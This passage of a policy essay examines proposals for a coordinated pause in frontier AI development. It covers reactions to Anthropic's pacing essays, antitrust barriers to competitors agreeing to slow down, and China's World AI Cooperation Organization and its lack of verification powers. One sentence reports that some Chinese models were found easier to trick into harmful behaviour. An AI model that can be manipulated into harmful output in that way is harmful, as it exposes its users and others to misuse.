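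Official Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay were similar. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’*, 2026). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Amodei asked for China's restraint and for stricter controls on China in the same essay, which made it easy for Beijing to dismiss the call for restraint as a cover for the controls.

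### Objections in the United States

Some Americans suspected Anthropic of the same motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the company was in effect asking the government to protect its position and wanted to suppress cheaper open-source models. Altman had earlier called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". Two days before the offer, OpenAI had argued that elected governments, not any single company, should decide the pace of AI development. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the article a "bait and switch", because coding tools that people supervise are very different from systems that improve themselves.

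Competitors were friendlier by September. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing down (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). President Trump was not persuaded, and said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

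Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thought that Anthropic was right to give a warning but had understated how hard a pause would be. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) observed that the word "China" never appears in the June article, although no global pause could work without Beijing. He added that chip designers and manufacturers would also have to take part. Amodei addressed the omission in his September essay, saying that global pacing would require China's cooperation, but he left it to governments to secure that cooperation.

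### Can competitors lawfully agree to slow down?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows down on its own does not violate it. But Anthropic's offer depends on competitors doing the same, and a mutual promise to delay better products looks like the sort of agreement the law forbids. Good intentions may not help, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

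Amodei wrote in September that some safety discussions would need a narrow waiver from antitrust rules. Altman replied two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one, and a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

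The government could remove much of this risk by ordering a slowdown or passing an exemption, but the Trump administration was unsympathetic. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety regulation and exemptions from competition law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the administration was calling the exemption request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

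Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for all joint safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller describes four existing legal routes and finds that they leave more room for such work than the debate suggests. Agreeing on when to release models is much harder to defend than sharing a method for testing them, so the part of Anthropic's offer that matters most for a pause also carries the greatest legal risk.

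### What a private leader can supply

A company is well placed to supply best-shot goods, which one good effort can provide for everyone. If Anthropic invents a reliable way to monitor training and publishes it, other developers can use it for free. Amodei hopes competition will spread such practices. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this tactic but objects that Anthropic is also speeding up the race by trying to stay in front, when it could set an example from second place.

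Anthropic can also give governments information they lack, such as how much of its research AI already does. Outside evaluators make that information more believable to Americans. They only partly solve Keohane's used-car problem for China, because Anthropic is starting with evaluators whom Chinese officials did not choose. The company also could not simply invite Chinese inspectors. In June the Commerce Department ordered it to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to two models.

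A company has a much weaker incentive to pause than a government does. A government can count the safety of its whole population as a benefit of pausing, whereas a company's owners receive only a tiny share of that benefit and bear the full loss of falling behind. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets its directors weigh the public interest against profit, so it may accept more of this loss than an ordinary company would. But a pause by Anthropic alone would still achieve little.

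Governments also have to provide the inspections abroad. Anthropic has no right to enter a Chinese data center, and the American government could get that right only by agreement with Beijing. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes jointly develop the technical skills needed. Governments would also have to punish violations and compel companies that refused to join. Anthropic could help design a pause and be among the first to comply, but it could not make OpenAI or a Chinese developer stop.

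## China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China, the trailing power in AI, has founded an international institution, a role that hegemonic stability theory predicts the strongest state will take. On July 16, 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its members will share training, technology and ideas about common standards. The agreement gives WAICO no power to inspect data centers or limit what anyone develops.

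### From proposal to agreement

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on July 26, 2025, at a yearly AI conference in Shanghai. The proposal included few details about how the organization would work, according to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026). Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). By the time of the signing, China was prioritizing training and technical cooperation for developing countries.

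Before the ceremony, no country had formally announced that it would join (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). The conference that opened the next day drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations (Shanghai Municipal Government, *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties*, 2026), so most of the governments present had not signed. Eight more countries joined by the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. In November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

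The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on November 6, and on November 18 Russia published its government's decision to accept it, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026). One more approval would be enough. The test ban treaty still hasn't taken effect after thirty years because not all of the 44 states it names have ratified it. A low threshold lets an organization start quickly but does nothing to bring in the countries that matter most.

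### What members have agreed to

The international law professor Magliveras (2026) gives the fullest account of the agreement. The agreement's four purposes are to make AI available to all, widen international cooperation, narrow the gap between countries that have the technology and those that lack it, and address AI's risks together. Any state may apply to join, and members must give a year's notice to leave.

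A Council of all the members makes the decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. The Council tries to reach consensus. If it fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of those could carry a vote against China's wishes. China has thus accepted some of the self-binding that Ikenberry recommends to leading states, though only over matters where losing a vote would do it little harm. It will also have influence beyond its vote, as the host and the source of most of the technology.

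Members will pay annual dues on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into contribution classes. The organization may also earn money from projects and accept donations from companies, individuals and other governments, if the Council approves and the money does not distort its work.

President Xi Jinping added Chinese pledges for the next five years, which Caixin Global lists:

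- 5,000 places on AI training courses for people from developing countries;
- centers for applying AI, run with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations;
- an AI system that warns of dangerous weather, installed in 30 countries.

The training is modest. If all the places went to the other 37 founding members, each would get about 27 a year. Even if each place cost $20,000, China would spend $20 million a year, less than the United States owes annually for the test ban's monitoring network.

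### Does any of it concern a pause?

None of WAICO's listed functions involves verification, limits on frontier development or a halt. The table compares what a pause would need with the closest provision Magliveras describes.

| What a pause would need | Closest provision in WAICO | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on AI development | Members coordinate strategies, rules and technical standards | Any agreed limit |
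| Inspection of data centers | None | A right to enter, inspectors and a duty to declare chips |
| Coverage of military projects | None, because the agreement covers civilian AI only | The sites where a secret project would be easiest to hide |
| A planned response to a breach | None | A procedure for judging violations, and penalties |
| The leading power's consent | Any state may apply | The United States |

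Chinese officials have presented the absence of limits as a reason to join. Three days after the signing, Xinhua reported that membership would not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. That assurance would appeal to a government that wants to catch up, but an organization meant to enforce a pause could not give it.

The Council could add to this mandate in small ways, since it can create working groups and one of its purposes is to address risks. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, had proposed that WAICO monitor compliance with safety standards, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, but the governments that signed in July chose a much weaker body.

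### Who stayed out

The United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India did not sign, and neither did any member of the European Union. Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*, suggests reasons for three of these absences. The Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI, the European Union already has its own AI law, and India is wary of a Chinese project that its rival Pakistan has joined. Ten African countries signed at first, which Hárs considers surprisingly few given China's influence on the continent. Three more signed in July.

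This membership would suit a development agency but not a pause. China is the only member that is home to a company training models near the frontier. Plan A estimates that China has 8 percent of the world's computing power, the United States 80 percent and everyone else 12 percent. Even if WAICO could inspect every data center in every member country, it would cover only 8 to 20 percent of the world's computing power.

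### The Kindleberger trap

The political scientist Joseph Nye coined the phrase "Kindleberger trap" in a January 2017 essay. He warned that the leaderless 1930s could recur if the United States withdrew and China preferred to free ride. Many Americans feared that China would do too much abroad, and Nye pointed out that it might also do too little.

The first half of the trap fits recent American policy on technology. The Trump administration rejected global governance of AI, cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy staff and, at the start of 2026, left two international groups that worked on digital rights and cyber skills, as Basu recounts. The second half, free riding by China, fits less well, because China proposed an organization, offered to host it, persuaded 37 countries to join and was the first to ratify the agreement.

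Most of what China has pledged is not a public good by the economists' definition, although *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) calls AI itself "an international public good". A training place given to a Kenyan engineer is no longer available to a Cambodian one, and China can decide who gets it. Such pledges are gifts to particular countries, closer to Eichengreen's side payments than to Kindleberger's open market.

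The AI models that Chinese companies release for anyone to download come much closer to a true public good. One person's copy leaves no less for others, and the developer can't take it back. Xi has encouraged such releases, and WAICO's functions include supporting them. Alicia García Herrero, an economist quoted in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), sees a commercial purpose too, because free models reduce what American companies can charge. But freely available models would make a pause harder to maintain. Inspectors couldn't recall them, and the more capable they are, the less work a secret project would have left to do.

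Kindleberger judged leadership by what a country does in a crisis, when leading requires sacrifice. WAICO has no emergency role, and China gives up no AI development to run it. In the earlier inequality, the cost C is small and the loss L is zero, so even a country well short of dominance has enough reason to supply such an organization. WAICO therefore counts against the prediction that a rising power will supply nothing, but it is not evidence that China would supply restraint, which would require a far greater sacrifice.

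### A service to poorer countries, or a bid for influence?

China presents WAICO as meeting a demand that richer countries have ignored. Xi called it an answer to "the call of the Global South", meaning developing countries (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) said in a commentary that earlier efforts, such as those of the G7 group of rich democracies, were partial and often left others out.

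There is real demand for the organization. At the Shanghai conference, Cambodia's prime minister asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office. In May, Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions, but two months later 29 governments signed. Signing shows that they want what China is offering, but not that they share its views on how to govern AI.

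Critics think China wants to shape the rules. Basu expects China to use WAICO to agree on positions with friendly states and then take those positions to the United Nations, where it would promote strong state control over technology. Michael Caster of the free speech organization ARTICLE 19 argues in the CEIAS collection that training officials and setting standards gradually changes what governments accept as normal. Hárs notes that China created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank as a parallel to older financial institutions in which Western countries would not give up their leading positions. He considers WAICO somewhat different because no other organization regulates AI, but thinks China could still shape it to suit its interests.

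Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, is more cautious. She thinks WAICO mostly brings together work China was already doing with individual countries, and that Chinese standards may spread more through products than through documents. She also thinks WAICO could make Chinese models safer for everyone who uses them if it encouraged better testing. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into harmful behavior than comparable Western ones.

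The two accounts are compatible. Gilpin thought the United States served its own interests when it built the postwar economy, and other countries still gained. Basu likewise says the United States shaped the rules of the internet to suit its values and companies. The Council's votes will be better evidence than statements of purpose. If members adopt a standard that Chinese companies dislike, the charge of Chinese control will weaken. The organization is not yet running, so the Council has held no votes.

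### Can two rivals both lead?

Kindleberger wanted one stabilizer, but some scholars think two rivals can share that role without an agreement. *Competing powers and global leadership in the 21st century* (2025) calls this "dual hegemony". It argues that China now concentrates on public goods in trade and the United States on those in international security, and that both contribute to stability.

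Kazakhstan joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the supply chains behind AI, because it wants technology from both China and the United States and a say in the rules (RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*). A country in this position gains from the competition because it can turn to one supplier if the other attaches unwelcome conditions.

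Dual supply works when each country's contribution is useful without the other's. Two training programs train more people than one, and a Chinese weather warning is just as accurate if the United States runs a separate system. Restraint in AI needs both countries at once, so two verification systems that each covered only one side could not replace a shared one. An American system would cover most of the world's computing power but miss China, whose secret AI training Americans fear, while a Chinese system would miss the United States.

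The choice between suppliers could also weaken enforcement. Coe and Vaynman found that the superpowers could stop the spread of nuclear weapons only when neither would shelter a country that the other was punishing. A state that lost access to American chips for breaking a pause might now ask China for replacements, unless the United States and China had agreed that neither would supply it.

### Do separate organizations make a common one less likely?

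American statements suggest that the United States will not join WAICO or give it any authority. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan aims to counter "Chinese influence in international governance bodies", and WAICO, which is headquartered in Shanghai, is an obvious target. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack," meaning everything from chips upward. Washington would probably reject a proposal for inspections made through WAICO, whatever its merits.

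Chinese statements are more mixed. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said in June that AI should not become an arena of confrontation (Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026)), and CGTN's commentary called WAICO "complementary, not contradictory". But according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese research institute describes two divergent paths, with WAICO on one and American export controls and technology blocs on the other. If officials in both countries adopt this view, each organization will acquire staff and members with a reason to resist a merger.

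So far WAICO has not stopped the two governments from talking. They agreed on an AI dialogue two months before the signing in Shanghai (CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)) and on the incident channel two months after it. Xi called for coordination at Shenzhen in November. China appears to work with developing countries through WAICO and deal with the United States separately. The Cold War superpowers also led opposing blocs while jointly supporting nuclear safeguards. WAICO probably makes a single worldwide AI organization less likely, but it has little effect on the chance of a US–China agreement, which depends on what the two governments want.

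WAICO might even help with part of a pause, the monitoring of data centers in third countries. A country could evade limits at home by renting computing power abroad, so inspectors would need access to those data centers. Several WAICO members, such as Malaysia, host large ones or hope to. These governments might be more willing to declare their chips if the request came from an organization in which they have a vote than if it came from Washington. The United States would still want its own inspectors to confirm the declarations.

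China would need American consent to inspect American data centers through WAICO, but it can open its own whenever it chooses. It could let a WAICO working group test monitoring equipment at a Chinese data center and invite American engineers to take the equipment apart. China's pledges in Shanghai did not include such an offer. Making one would expose some Chinese secrets, and it would give Washington better evidence of China's willingness to accept verification than any increase in WAICO's membership.
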